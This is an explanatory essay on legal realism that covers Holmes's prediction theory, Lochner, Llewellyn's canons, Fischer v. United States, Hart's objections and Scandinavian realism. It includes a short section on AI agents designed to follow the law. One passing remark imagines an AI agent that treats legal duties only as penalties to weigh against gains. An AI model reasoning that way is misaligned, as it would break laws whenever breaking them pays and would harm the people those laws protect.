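# Legal realism, judicial policy choice and what an AI that follows the law is following

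## What did the legal realists claim about judging?

Legal realism is the view that judicial decisions often depend heavily on factors other than legal rules and reasons. It took shape in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly among law professors at Columbia and Yale. Their chief inspiration was the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who had argued in 1897 that statements about the law are predictions of what courts will do. The realists opposed formalism, the view that judges can and should decide cases by applying legal rules to facts, without choosing policy.

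### Statutes, precedent and the courts

American judges work mainly with enacted texts and precedents. The enacted texts are statutes, which a legislature passes in fixed words, and a constitution, which prevails over any statute that conflicts with it. Precedents are earlier decisions that later courts treat as a guide or as binding. Lawyers call the practice of following them stare decisis. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts developed much of the law of contract and of accidents through precedent, with little help from legislatures.

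A lawsuit begins in a trial court, where a judge or jury hears the witnesses and decides what happened. The losing side may appeal. Appellate judges sit in panels, mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, and decide whether that court got the law right. They explain their decisions in published opinions that lower courts must follow. Few disputes reach an appellate court. When the law is plain and nobody contests the facts, people tend to settle or never sue, so anyone who studies appellate opinions sees a disproportionate share of hard cases.

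The legal philosopher Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, breaks formalism into two claims. The first is that the legitimate legal reasons in a case justify exactly one outcome, at least across some important range of cases. The second is that a judge can reach that outcome without drawing on moral or political philosophy. What he calls vulgar formalism adds that judging is mechanical deduction, a view he thinks nobody now defends. Sophisticated formalists accept that finding the valid sources, interpreting them and discarding the irrelevant ones takes skill and argument, but they hold that a judge who does this properly will still arrive at one answer.

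### *Lochner v. New York*

The case that critics of formalism cite most often concerned a bakery in Utica. New York law limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*, the state charged the owner, Joseph Lochner, in 1901 because his employee Aman Schmitter had worked more than sixty hours in one week. Two state appeals courts upheld the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four.

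Justice Rufus Peckham's majority opinion, which Open Casebook's *Lochner v. New York (1905)* reprints in edited form, is structured as a deduction. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. Liberty includes the right to buy and sell labour. A state may restrict that right under its "police powers", which cover safety, health, morals and the general welfare. A cap on bakers' hours serves none of these, so the cap is void.

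The argument depends almost entirely on its last step. Peckham conceded that baking might be less healthy than some trades, though he thought it much healthier than others. He required more than "some small amount of unhealthiness", because otherwise a legislature could also cap the hours of bank clerks and lawyers. The Court had recently upheld an eight-hour day for miners, but he distinguished that case by pointing to the particular dangers of mines and smelters. Peckham denied that he was substituting the Court's judgment for the legislature's, but the amendment contains no measure of how unhealthy a trade must be before its hours can be limited, so he had to take one from outside it.

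Holmes, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the majority had decided the case on an economic theory that much of the country rejected. "The 14th Amendment does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", he wrote. Spencer was the English philosopher of "survival of the fittest", a doctrine that businessmen of the time embraced, according to the ABA Journal's *April 17, 1905, New York's Bakeshop Labor Law Overturned*. Holmes listed restrictions on contract that courts had long accepted, such as Sunday closing laws, usury laws and bans on lotteries. He would have struck down a statute only if any rational and fair person would have to admit that it infringed fundamental principles of American law. That test is also a policy choice, which favours legislative majorities, and the amendment's text does not state it either.

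Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate dissent, which two colleagues joined, may be more telling. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's summary, Harlan thought the legislature had reasonably treated conditions in bakeries as a matter of public health. So a judge could accept that health was the proper question and still vote to uphold the law. Of the 21 appellate judges who voted on the hours law in the three courts, 11 thought it valid. By 1937 the Supreme Court had changed course and upheld a state minimum-wage law under the same words of the same amendment.

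### Circular concepts

The judges in *Lochner* disagreed over a vague word. Felix Cohen (1935), in *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach*, argued that legal concepts can hide a choice even where judges agree. He opened with a satire about a heaven where legal concepts live without any contact with human affairs and jurists must drink a potion of forgetfulness to enter (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant*).

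His main example was the law of trade names. Courts had once stopped rivals from copying a name so that customers would not buy inferior goods by mistake. By the 1930s they were forbidding the copying even where no customer was at risk of confusion. They reasoned that a firm that makes a name attractive through advertising or quality has produced something valuable, and that whatever is valuable is property. They concluded that the firm owns the name and that courts should stop others from taking it.

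Cohen objected that the value depends on the protection. If any soap maker could use the word "Palmolive", the word would be worth no more to one firm than a convenient package size, and a court would find no property to protect. By protecting the name, the court creates the value that it gives as its reason for protecting it. Cohen pointed out that the reverse circular argument is no better or worse: courts do not protect the word, so it has no value, so they need not protect it.

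He argued, without calling the protection wrong, that whether it benefits society depends on questions judges had skipped. They had not asked whether there are enough equally attractive words for every seller, whether the state should give the best ones to whoever comes first, or whether exclusive names help people buy wisely or make it easier for a firm to lower the quality of the product behind a trusted word. Until judges faced such questions, he thought, their reasoning was "economic prejudice masquerading in the cloak of legal logic". This criticism applies to judges who derive a right from a value that the right itself creates, but not to a judge who protects a trade name because a statute requires it.

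### The hunch

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that in difficult cases he read everything, thought it over, and then waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question to the decision. He said he decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. He knew how this would sound, so he presented it humorously by citing Rabelais's Judge Bridlegoose, who studies the papers at length and then rolls dice.

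In one patent suit, Hutcheson had to decide whether a device was a true invention or merely a mechanical improvement. He told the lawyers that he would give his mind a chance to hunch it out. His hunch was that it was an invention, and he then wrote an opinion to support that conclusion. By his account, both lawyers accepted the result, though one trusted intuition and the other wanted logic. He distinguished the judgment from the "apologia" for it. The reasons in an opinion show how a judge defends a result, but they may reveal little about how he reached it.

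He recommended the practice but put limits on it. The judge must find a legal category that at least plausibly supports the result. The judge may come close to inventing one but can never quite do so, because a new category has to fit in among the old ones.

One judge's recollection of his own thinking is weak evidence for a general theory. It also leaves open what a hunch consists of. An experienced judge's intuition may be mostly legal knowledge applied quickly, in which case the decision still rests on the law. Many years later, Guthrie and Wistrich complained in *Blinking on the Bench* that decades of argument between formalists and realists had produced little hard evidence for either view.

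### Two correct readings

Karl Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, moved the argument from the judge's mind to the legal materials. Llewellyn taught at Columbia and led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law. He said that orthodox doctrine lets a later court read a precedent as settling only what was strictly necessary to its result, so that any difference in the facts is a reason to disregard it. The court may also, just as properly, read the same precedent as settling the rule its judges announced, and apply that rule to new facts wherever its reason extends. Llewellyn counted 26 different ways of handling precedent in one day's opinions from a good state court. He regarded every one as correct, so he thought it silly to accuse judges of twisting precedents, since the accusation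 assumes that a precedent has only one meaning.

Llewellyn said the same was true of statutes. Lawyers use maxims called canons of construction to argue about what a statute means. Llewellyn listed 28 of them in a column headed "thrust" and put an answer to each in a facing column headed "parry". The twenty-second thrust, known as *ejusdem generis*, is that general words following a list apply only to things of the same kind as those listed. The parry is that this canon is only an aid to finding the meaning and does not justify reading a statute more narrowly than the legislature intended.

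The pair figured in the Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024). Prosecutors alleged that Joseph Fischer joined the crowd that broke into the Capitol on January 6, 2021 and forced Congress to suspend its count of the electoral votes. One clause of a federal statute punishes anyone who corruptly destroys, alters or conceals a document or other object to keep it out of an official proceeding. The next clause punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. The trial judge held that the second clause did not cover Fischer's alleged conduct, a divided appeals court held that it did, and the Supreme Court narrowed the clause again, six to three.

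Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the thrust, using the example of a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell at or throw things at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has still obeyed the sign, because the listed examples all involve direct interference with the animals. He reasoned that the second clause likewise covers only impairing documents, testimony and other things used in the proceeding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett answered in dissent that the canon suits a list ending in a catchall, whereas this statute contains two separate prohibitions. Her example was a rule suspending any player who punches an opponent or "otherwise interrupts" the game. Players who storm the field during a kick, she argued, have plainly broken that rule.

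*Fischer* supports Llewellyn up to a point. Able judges applied familiar tools to one sentence and disagreed, and nothing in the canon itself could settle whether to use it. But Barrett argued from the structure of the statute that the canon did not fit, rather than just reciting a contrary maxim. Some of Llewellyn's pairs look contradictory in a table but work in practice as a presumption and the conditions that defeat it. Judges can argue about those conditions, and one side may have the better argument.

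Llewellyn did not think judges could do as they liked. He estimated, without giving a tally, that in roughly six appeals out of ten the court sees the sense of the situation so clearly that lining up the authorities is almost automatic. He also held that a technique stops being correct when a judge uses it for anything other than what the court honestly sees as good sense, and that the traditions of judicial office set severe limits. Those six in ten appeals are easy mostly because judges trained in the same tradition see a situation alike, even though the rules alone would have allowed other outcomes.

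### Three claims that are often merged

People who call themselves realists about courts may mean any of the following:

- The law permits more than one outcome in the case.
- Factors outside the law explain which outcome the judge chooses.
- Those factors are partisan, meaning that the judge favours the results a political party or ideology would want.

None of these claims follows from the one above it. The law may leave a question open, and judges may fill the gap from professional habit or ordinary decency rather than politics. Outside factors can also decide a case where the law is clear, because a judge may misread or ignore it. The Texas trial lawyer Zach Wolfe distinguishes these two problems in Five Minute Law's *Can AI Meet the Legal Realist Challenge?* and illustrates the first from his own practice. Texas opinions conflict on whether an employee who breaks a promise not to compete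 has caused the "irreparable injury" that a temporary injunction requires. Judges usually cite the cases on their side and leave out the rest. In Wolfe's experience, the trial judge actually does what he thinks is fair.

According to Leiter, most of the realists held the first two claims and had little interest in the third. They thought judges respond to recurring patterns of fact that strike most lawyers the same way, which they called situation types. Herman Oliphant, a realist, pointed out that courts found ways to enforce a promise not to compete when the seller of a business had made it to the buyer, but found ways to invalidate it when an employee had made it to an employer. This difference could be predicted from the facts but not from general contract doctrine. In commercial disputes the realists expected judges to use normal business practice as their benchmark, and neither Llewellyn,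 writing on sales, nor Underhill Moore, writing on the cashing of cheques, considered a judge's political party. Leiter had earlier proposed, in *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence* (1997), that the realists were all united by one descriptive claim, that judges respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts.

Dagan (2024) argues in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism* that Leiter understates how much indeterminacy the realists found in authoritative legal sources. Cohen also fits Leiter's portrait awkwardly, since his charge that economic prejudice lay behind the law of trade names was about power, though hardly about political parties. The distinction is still worth keeping, because which judge hears a case matters much more when judges follow their politics than when they share a sense of what is fair between a buyer and a seller. *Fischer* is an ambiguous example. National Review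 remarked that the lineup "wasn't quite the usual", because Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the conservatives while Barrett wrote for herself and the two remaining liberals. But a partisan account would have predicted the other seven votes.

### Was there ever a formalist age?

In his book *Beyond the Formalist-Realist Divide*, the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha attacked the usual story that formalism ruled American law from the 1870s until the realists overthrew it. He collected passages from the supposedly formalist era in which judges and lawyers said openly that judges make law and that politics affects them. An unsigned essay of 1870 called it impossible to cut politics out of the judicial mind, and Theodore Roosevelt said in 1908 that court decisions on economic questions depend on the judges' economic philosophy. Tamanaha concluded that legal theorists had framed their debates around two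 extreme positions that jurists do not hold.

Leiter grants that Tamanaha caught several later writers, including Jerome Frank, misdescribing their predecessors, but he doubts that the quotations prove more. To show that no formalist age existed, Tamanaha would need to establish how common the sceptical remarks were and how other lawyers received them. Historians can, after all, call the 1980s a time of free-market thinking even though socialists kept publishing throughout the decade. Leiter also objects that Tamanaha equates realism with the view that judges vote according to their politics, so much of his evidence of early realism concerns a thesis the realists did not advance. *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy 2021) finds that a strong form of formalism, in which the law has no gaps and judges never make law, was prominent in the thought of Christopher Columbus Langdell and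 Joseph Henry Beale, both of Harvard. Tamanaha's correction seems sound as a warning against caricature, but it does not settle whether legal reasons pick out one result in contested appeals, since the answer does not depend on how many people held either view in 1890.

### Law-following AI

The same disagreement now matters in practice to people who design AI agents. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means, whatever its user wants. Its advocates argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints than a developer's own values, because legislatures and courts make law in public and under some democratic control. This argument is strong if formalism is right, since the agent would be following rules that the public had made. But if the realists are right about contested cases, the public's rules allow several answers in those cases, and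 an agent that obeys the courts is following a choice that particular judges made on other grounds. How far this weakens the argument depends on how many of the legal questions the agent meets are open, and on whether judges settle them by a widely shared sense of fair dealing or by their politics.

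## Is law a prediction of what courts will do?

Holmes set out his theory in *The Path of the Law*, a speech he gave on January 8, 1897, at the dedication of a new hall for Boston University's law school. He was then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. He began with why people pay lawyers. Judges can call on the whole power of the state to enforce their orders, and people want to know when they risk facing something so much stronger than themselves. Holmes concluded that law students learn to predict when courts will use that power.

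Holmes treated everything in a law library as material for predicting what courts will do. He thought textbooks and statutes use general terms so that lawyers can remember these predictions more easily. A lawyer describing a contract doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made it, because he foresees that a court will act the same way regardless of the hat. Holmes applied the idea to rights and duties too. He said a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that someone who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court.

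Later in the speech he explained why logic alone is a poor guide to what courts will do. A judge can give any conclusion a logical form, for instance by finding an implied condition in a contract. But the conclusion depends on a judgment, often an unconscious one, about which competing policies matter more. The realists built on this passage as much as on the remark about prediction.

### The bad man

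Holmes wanted his audience to keep law apart from morality, so he asked them to look at it as a "bad man" would. This man wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, but cares nothing for the ethical rules his neighbours believe in. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, and does not care "two straws" whether the law is a system of reason or a deduction from axioms. Holmes largely agreed with him, and said that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

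Holmes's bad man is useful because law and morality share so many words. Holmes told the story of a parson who, three hundred years earlier, had preached about a man who helped to torture a saint and then died in torment. The man was alive, heard the sermon, and sued. The chief justice told the jury that the parson was not liable, because he had spoken innocently and without malice. By Holmes's time, a court could hold someone liable for a false statement that was plainly likely to do harm, whatever his motive, yet lawyers still wrote "malicious" in their pleadings. Anyone who took the word in its moral sense would have wrongly predicted when a client would be held liable.

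Priel (2016), in *Holmes's 'Path of the Law' as Non-Analytic Jurisprudence*, compares Holmes's bad man to a statistical control. When a good woman keeps a promise, an observer cannot tell whether she is following the law or her conscience. The bad man has no conscience, so anything he does to stay out of trouble must be a response to the law. Holmes asked his listeners to adopt this outlook only "for the moment". He insisted that he was not being cynical, and called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life".

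### A contract as a choice

Holmes applied the method most aggressively to contracts. He said that a contractual duty is a forecast that a court will award damages for a breach, "and nothing else". He cited Lord Coke, an English judge of the early seventeenth century, who had objected to a court forcing a man to grant a lease he had promised. Coke reasoned that the man had meant to keep a choice between granting the lease and paying damages for not granting it. Courts do sometimes order people to perform their contracts, and jail those who refuse, under a branch of law called equity. Holmes conceded that one can speak of a duty in an ordinary sense in those cases, but thought such orders too exceptional to shape the theory.

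Suppose a supplier would gain 100 by breaking a contract and selling his goods elsewhere. The buyer would lose 300, and a court would award her that sum. The chance that the supplier has to pay is one in four, so his expected payment is 75 and breaking the contract leaves him 25 better off on average. A bad man who does not mind risk, and who has no lawyers' fees or reputation to worry about, will break it. He would keep it if the chance of paying rose above one in three. On average, the buyer recovers 75 of the 300 she loses.

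The example shows an ambiguity in Holmes. Suppose the 0.25 figure arises because only half of such buyers sue and half of those who sue collect, although every court that hears the case orders payment. The supplier certainly has a duty if a duty is a prediction of what a court will do when a buyer sues, but he seems to have none if it is a prediction that he will actually have to pay, since he probably won't. Holmes's wording supports both readings, because he spoke of what courts will do and also of "the incidence of the public force". A good adviser would tell the supplier both that a court would order him to pay if the buyer sued and that he will probably never have to.

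Priel reads Holmes's claim about contracts as an empirical one. He imagines a critic who cites the maxim *pacta sunt servanda*, that people must keep their agreements. Holmes would ask what a court would do to someone who broke one, and the critic would have to answer that the court would make him pay damages. The claim describes the remedies that common-law courts happened to offer, so a person can accept it and still think every breach morally wrong. It would not be true of a legal system whose officials made sure that people performed their contracts.

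### A definition, or advice to clients?

Llewellyn made a similar claim to new law students at Columbia, in lectures he published in 1930 as *The Bramble Bush*. He told them that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. In the 1951 edition he called these "unhappy words" when left undeveloped, and at best a very partial statement of the truth, because one job of law is to control and guide officials. This is a large concession, since no official could ever break the law if it were simply whatever officials do.

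A lawyer can read such remarks as a definition of law or as advice on finding out what a client needs to know. Tuzet, in *What Is Wrong with Legal Realism?* (2013), favours the second reading of Holmes and sets out two pieces of reasoning to support it. The bad man reasons about what to do: he wants to avoid sanctions, and a court will probably sanction him unless he does a certain thing, so he has to do it. The legal scholar who adopts the bad man's outlook reasons only about what will happen: courts will probably enforce a legal duty, and this person has not performed his, so a court will probably sanction him.

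The scholar's reasoning is sound, but it starts from the premise that something is a legal duty. She therefore has to identify duties before she makes any forecast, so defining a duty as the forecast would be circular. Tuzet admits that some of Holmes's sentences are hard to reconcile with the milder reading. Holmes said that duties are "nothing but prophecies", and he criticised theorists who treat a duty as existing apart from the consequences of breaching it.

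Leiter defends the later realists in a similar way. In his 2007 book *Naturalizing Jurisprudence*, which Tuzet quotes, he argued that the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart "misread the Realists as answering philosophical questions of conceptual analysis". On Leiter's view, they were explaining how judges decide cases. They claimed that legal reasons often leave a case open, and that claim presupposes some account of which reasons count as legal. So, he argues, they needed a theory of law like Hart's rather than a rival to it. This reading fits most of what Llewellyn and Oliphant wrote, but it fits Holmes less well, for the reasons Tuzet gives.

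Hart published the best-known criticism of the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, he gave statements like those of Holmes and Llewellyn some credit, calling them "great exaggerations of some truths about law unduly neglected". He made at least five objections to the theory, some more damaging than others.

### Courts exist only through rules

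In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart imagines a community whose members understand decisions and predictions of decisions but have no concept of a rule. In that community, nothing would distinguish a judge's decision from anyone else's. A person becomes a judge because rules give her authority to decide cases. Those rules cannot be predictions of what courts will do, because one has to know what counts as a court before predicting its decisions. Legislatures also get their authority from rules, so even sceptics who call statutes mere "sources" of law rely on rules about who can enact a statute.

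This objection refutes the claim that law consists only of predictions. Hart granted, however, that the sceptics may never have meant to deny these background rules, because nearly all their examples concern the rights and duties of private people. A lawyer advising a client can take the existence of the courts for granted, so the objection does not count against using the theory to advise clients.

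### A judge does not predict herself

Hart observed that a judge who punishes someone is guided by the rule and punishes him because he broke it. A spectator might treat the rule as a prediction that judges will probably punish such conduct, but that prediction is no use to the judge. Justice Barrett could not have worked out what the obstruction statute in *Fischer* meant by predicting her own vote, because her vote depended on what she thought the statute meant.

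A trial judge who wants to avoid a reversal can ask what the appeal court would do. But the appeal judges then face the question themselves, and the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict. A defender of Holmes could reply that judges' statements of the law only disguise free choices. Hart thought some judges may reach a result by hunch and then pick a rule to make it look justified, but he compared most decisions to the moves of an experienced chess player. Such a player may not think about the rules as she moves, yet she would cite them if challenged, and she criticises others who break them. On this account, Hutcheson's hunches would be consistent with following rules.

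Hart accepted that private people and their advisers predict what courts will do, but he said their predictions usually depend on knowing that judges accept certain rules, just as one can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. The realists had counterexamples, such as the rulings on promises not to compete that Oliphant cited. Hart left room for such cases because he held that every general rule has an "open texture", meaning that it applies clearly to some things and doubtfully to others. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates. He said that in doubtful cases a lawyer can often usefully offer only "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

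This objection limits the prediction theory to people who are not deciding the case. Lawyers can still use the theory to advise clients, since clients never decide their own cases.

### Obligations without risk

Hart argues in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that having an obligation is different from being likely to be punished. If a gunman orders someone to hand over his money, we would say that the victim was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to pay. And a man whom the army has called up still has an obligation to report for duty even if he has fled the country or bribed the police or the court, and so has no chance of being punished. If an obligation were a likelihood of punishment, it would be contradictory to say that he has an obligation without any likelihood of punishment, but nobody finds this contradictory.

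Holmes's defender can answer that the prediction is conditional, and that a court would punish this man if he came before it. This answer covers the man who fled abroad and the supplier whose buyer never sues, but not the man who bribed the court, because that court would let him go. The defender then has to predict what an honest court would do, and an honest court here means one that decides according to the law, so the definition relies on the idea it was supposed to replace.

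Hart also had a more basic complaint. People who accept a rule treat a breach as a justification for punishing the offender, not only as a sign that punishment will follow. The bad man is indifferent to this, so a lawyer who advises only bad men may ignore it. She can still tell the supplier that he owes the money and that the buyer will probably never collect. Tuzet draws on the American legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's point that a bad man can accurately report that the law obligates him to pay his taxes, even though he pays only to avoid punishment. The lawyer's advice then includes statements about obligation as well as forecasts of what the client will suffer.

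### A final decision can still be a mistake

Hart argued that a supreme court can be mistaken about the law, even though nobody can overrule it except by changing the law. He compared the court to the official scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is, in a sense, whatever he says it is. But he still has a duty to apply the rule, and if he records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, he has made a mistake, even though the run counts. The players' own statements of the score are unofficial applications of the same rule, and Hart thought it would be absurd to treat them as failed predictions whenever the scorer disagreed.

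Hart imagined a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players could only predict the scorer's rulings, and the scorer could never be wrong. Cricket could turn into this game if bad rulings became common enough and the players kept accepting them. Courts could change in the same way. Hart said that a rule binds judges at a given time if they generally comply with it and most of them would treat a departure as wrong. He thought modern courts clearly meet both conditions, but he did not count cases.

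Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* is a problem for his own theory that law is a prediction of what courts will do. He already knew how his colleagues had voted when he wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment did not forbid the bakery law, so he cannot have been predicting that decision. He might have replied that he was only weighing policies differently, since he complained in 1897 that people blame dissenters as if one side had made an arithmetic mistake. But then his statement about what the amendment does not enact would be hard to take literally.

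Hart conceded more to the sceptics when the doubt concerns the most basic rules, such as whether a court must follow its own precedents. In such cases, he wrote, "all that succeeds is success". For example, an English criminal appeal court once ruled that it need not follow its own precedents in cases about personal liberty. Whether it had that power might have seemed entirely open before the ruling, but lawyers afterwards accepted that it did.

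The objection has little force for most legal advice, because a client who has lost in the highest court gets no help from hearing that the judges were mistaken. It matters more to a client who is planning decades ahead. An employer who relied on *Lochner* in 1905 would have wanted to know whether later judges would consider it wrong, as they did by 1937.

### Law outside the courtroom

Most people who follow the law never see a judge. In *The Variety of Laws*, Hart asks why a theory should attend to the bad man and neglect the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. On Hart's account, the criminal law works mainly by giving people standards that they apply to themselves, and courts and punishments are there for when this fails. Describing the law only through what courts do is like describing the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire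 and the scorer, which leaves out how the players use them.

Hart's best example is the difference between a fine and a tax. Holmes had asked what difference it makes to a bad man whether the state fines him or taxes him the same amount for the same act. He could think of only two further legal disadvantages of doing something prohibited, and he thought both of little importance: a contract to do it is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has to pay all the damages cannot recover a share from the other wrongdoers. For the puzzled man, the difference is obvious. A company that learns only that dumping waste will cost it 10,000 does not know whether it may pay and carry on or must stop. Hart allowed that the line can blur, for instance when inflation makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully and the offence becomes common.

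Priel considers a version of this criticism from the contract scholar Stephen Smith, who argues that some people will behave differently if the law requires them to perform than if it lets them either perform or pay. Priel replies that Holmes never denied this. On Priel's account, some people do treat the law as imposing obligations, but those who don't are no worse off legally, so the bad man's view is the more accurate picture of what the law requires.

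That reply works only if "what the law requires" means what courts will impose, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out a large part of a lawyer's work. Many clients want to comply, and a lawyer who tells them only the odds and size of the penalty for a breach has not answered their question. Of Hart's five objections, this one most weakens the prediction theory as advice. A lawyer can avoid it by limiting the theory to clients who want to know only their exposure, who could include an AI agent that weighs penalties against gains.

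### What it means to accept a rule

Hart calls what the bad man lacks the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), argues that this cannot mean the outlook of an insider, though many readers have taken it that way. The bad man is himself an insider, since he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it. If Hart had meant the insider's outlook, his complaint that Holmes left it out would make no sense.

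Hart meant acceptance of a rule. In Shapiro's reconstruction, a person accepts a rule when she intends to follow it, criticises others who do not, using words like "ought" and "wrong", and does not object when other people make such criticisms. She need not think the rule morally good. She may accept it from habit, to fit in, or out of long-term self-interest, and a judge may apply the law just to collect her pay. Hart added that a legal system is most stable when people also feel morally bound by it.

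Shapiro thinks theories that centre on sanctions fail in three ways. First, they leave out one of the reasons people have for obeying. Second, they cannot explain how a legal system exists, because on Hart's account there is no system unless officials accept the rules that identify valid law. Third, they make legal talk unintelligible. People reproach themselves for breaking a rule but not for departing from a habit, such as saying "um", because a habit sets no standard. The second argument will persuade only those who already accept Hart's account of a legal system. The other two rest on facts about how people behave and speak that a realist has no reason to deny.

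Leiter, the realists' main modern defender, now wants legal philosophers to go back to Hart. In *The Most Important Problem of Contemporary Legal Philosophy* (2022), he complains that they have forgotten much of what Hart taught, taken up pointless metaphysical inquiries and misunderstood the internal point of view. Hart borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that being in a mental state is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. So for Hart, judges accept the rules if they say the right things and act accordingly, and nothing else about their minds is relevant.

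Few philosophers are behaviourists now, and many readers object that a judge could say and do all this without meaning it. Leiter thinks that once we give up Ryle's view, we should doubt that such a judge has taken the internal point of view, since she does not feel that the rules are in some sense obligatory. He also thinks that judges usually do feel this, even in wicked regimes. The Nazi judge Roland Freisler declared that legal and moral requirements could not be divided, and Leiter finds it surprising that such judges kept saying such things even in the face of defeat if they were only pretending. This evidence is thin, because a judge in a dictatorship has obvious reasons to keep professing loyalty until the end.

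Whether judges accept the rules sincerely or only outwardly affects how well anyone can predict their decisions. A judge who believes in the rules and a judge who follows them for her salary will decide alike as long as their employers reward rule-following. If new employers begin to reward something else, only the first judge is likely to keep following the rules. To predict this, one has to ask what judges believe and feel. Hart avoided that question, and Leiter credits Alf Ross, a Danish realist who treated statements of legal validity as predictions, with taking it more seriously.

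## Can law be explained as psychological and social fact?

Ross was one of the Scandinavian legal realists, a group of Swedish and Danish scholars who wanted to describe law using only what someone could in principle observe, such as behaviour, feelings, habits and force. The American realists were just as keen on facts, but Sherbaniuk, in *Scandinavian Realism*, finds that the two schools had little else in common. The Americans studied how judges and officials behave, while the Scandinavians asked how a whole legal system works and what words such as "right" and "duty" stand for.

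### Rights and duties as imaginary powers

Axel Hägerström, who held a chair of philosophy at Uppsala from 1911 to 1933, founded the school. In *Inquiries into the Nature of Law and Morals* (1953), a posthumous English collection of his essays, he asked what fact makes a house someone's property. He rejected the answer that the state protects the owner's possession, because the state steps in only after the owner has lost the house, and only if he can prove his title, whereas people think he had the right all along. He also rejected the answer that the state commands everyone else to leave the house alone. In an ordinary dispute both sides honestly believe the house is theirs, so the loser never knew of a command addressed to him and did not disobey one. The court still makes him give up the house, on the ground that he infringed the other person's right.

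He argued similarly about duties. If a criminal escapes prosecution until the time limit runs out, the state can no longer punish him, yet nobody denies that he broke a legal duty. This example also counts against Holmes's view of duties as predictions.

Hägerström concluded that no fact corresponds to a right or a duty. People imagine a right as an invisible power over a thing, separate from actual control of it, and they fight harder when they believe they have it. He traced this belief to magic. In the Roman ceremony of *mancipatio*, a buyer gripped a slave and declared before five witnesses that the man was his. The declaration was false when he made it, because he became the owner only when the seller took the piece of copper the buyer had thrown into a scale. Hägerström thought the Romans used the words to create that invisible power, much as a magician uses a spell.

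Hägerström's argument rules out protection and commands as the fact behind a legal right, but there is at least one other candidate. On Hart's account, a person owns a house if the rules that officials accept identify her as its owner. Sherbaniuk adds that Hägerström seems never to have considered that people might talk about rights to guide conduct rather than to report facts. Bjarup (2005), in *The Philosophy of Scandinavian Legal Realism*, argues that Hägerström relied on a metaphysical view of his own, that the world in time and space consists of causal regularities without any values.

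Vilhelm Lundstedt, a jurist and Hägerström's disciple, applied these ideas to the courts. He argued that courts regularly make trespassers pay damages, and that "right" is only a label for the favourable position owners enjoy as a result. He therefore thought it was backwards to say that an owner gets damages because a trespasser infringed his right. Lundstedt also attacked what he called the method of justice, by which judges look for the just result in each case. Suppose a poor man with many children and a sick wife has injured a wealthy bachelor. A judge who cared only about justice would hesitate to make the poor man pay, and would also have to consider whether other defendants had inherited their clumsiness or were nervous by temperament. Judges' feelings about such things differ, so no regular law of accidents would survive.

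Lundstedt thought that courts fortunately do not work this way, while the Texas lawyer Wolfe says that trial judges do what they think is fair when the precedents conflict. Both may be right about different cases. But Lundstedt's reversal does not explain how a judge can justify an award in today's trespass case. She cannot justify it just by observing that courts usually make one, because she needs to treat the practice as a rule.

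### Rules that nobody commands

Hägerström devoted most of his legal philosophy to attacking the many theorists who had explained law as the will of a ruler. He pointed out that a king has usually never heard of most of the laws in his kingdom, and may sympathise with people who break some of them. Some members of a parliament vote against bills that become law. Between sessions members have no power to decide anything, yet the laws stay in force. Most citizens obey the rules that affect them and never think about the rest. He thought the legal machinery runs on "a mighty complex of feelings": people feel a duty to respect restrictions, feel stronger when they claim what they regard as their rights, and fear how their neighbours will react to a breach.

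Karl Olivecrona, a law professor at Lund who edited Hägerström's essays, developed this into a theory of rules in *Law as Fact* (1939). When a sergeant orders a soldier to halt, one person is trying to influence what another does. A statute against theft also has the form of an order, but no particular person gives it. Olivecrona called such rules "independent imperatives". Rabanos (2021), in *La máquina del derecho y sus engranajes*, stresses that in Olivecrona's view these rules express nobody's will and work because people already believe they have a duty to obey whatever comes from the constitution.

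According to Spaak (2014), in *Legislation*, Olivecrona thought a new rule gets its effect from people's reverence for the constitution, which sets out who may make law and by what procedure. When lawmakers put a draft through that procedure, people transfer their respect for the constitution to the new text and treat it as a pattern for their conduct. Olivecrona wrote that lawmakers can therefore "play on our minds as on a musical instrument". The same attitude prevents anyone else from making law, because people ignore orders that have not gone through the procedure.

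Olivecrona compared the attitude to a river that drives a power station, and each new statute to another power line. The attitude has to be maintained, so the state must also apply force. Rabanos notes that, for Olivecrona, the direct effect of force on the people it reaches matters less than its indirect effect of making everyone else more willing to accept the rules.

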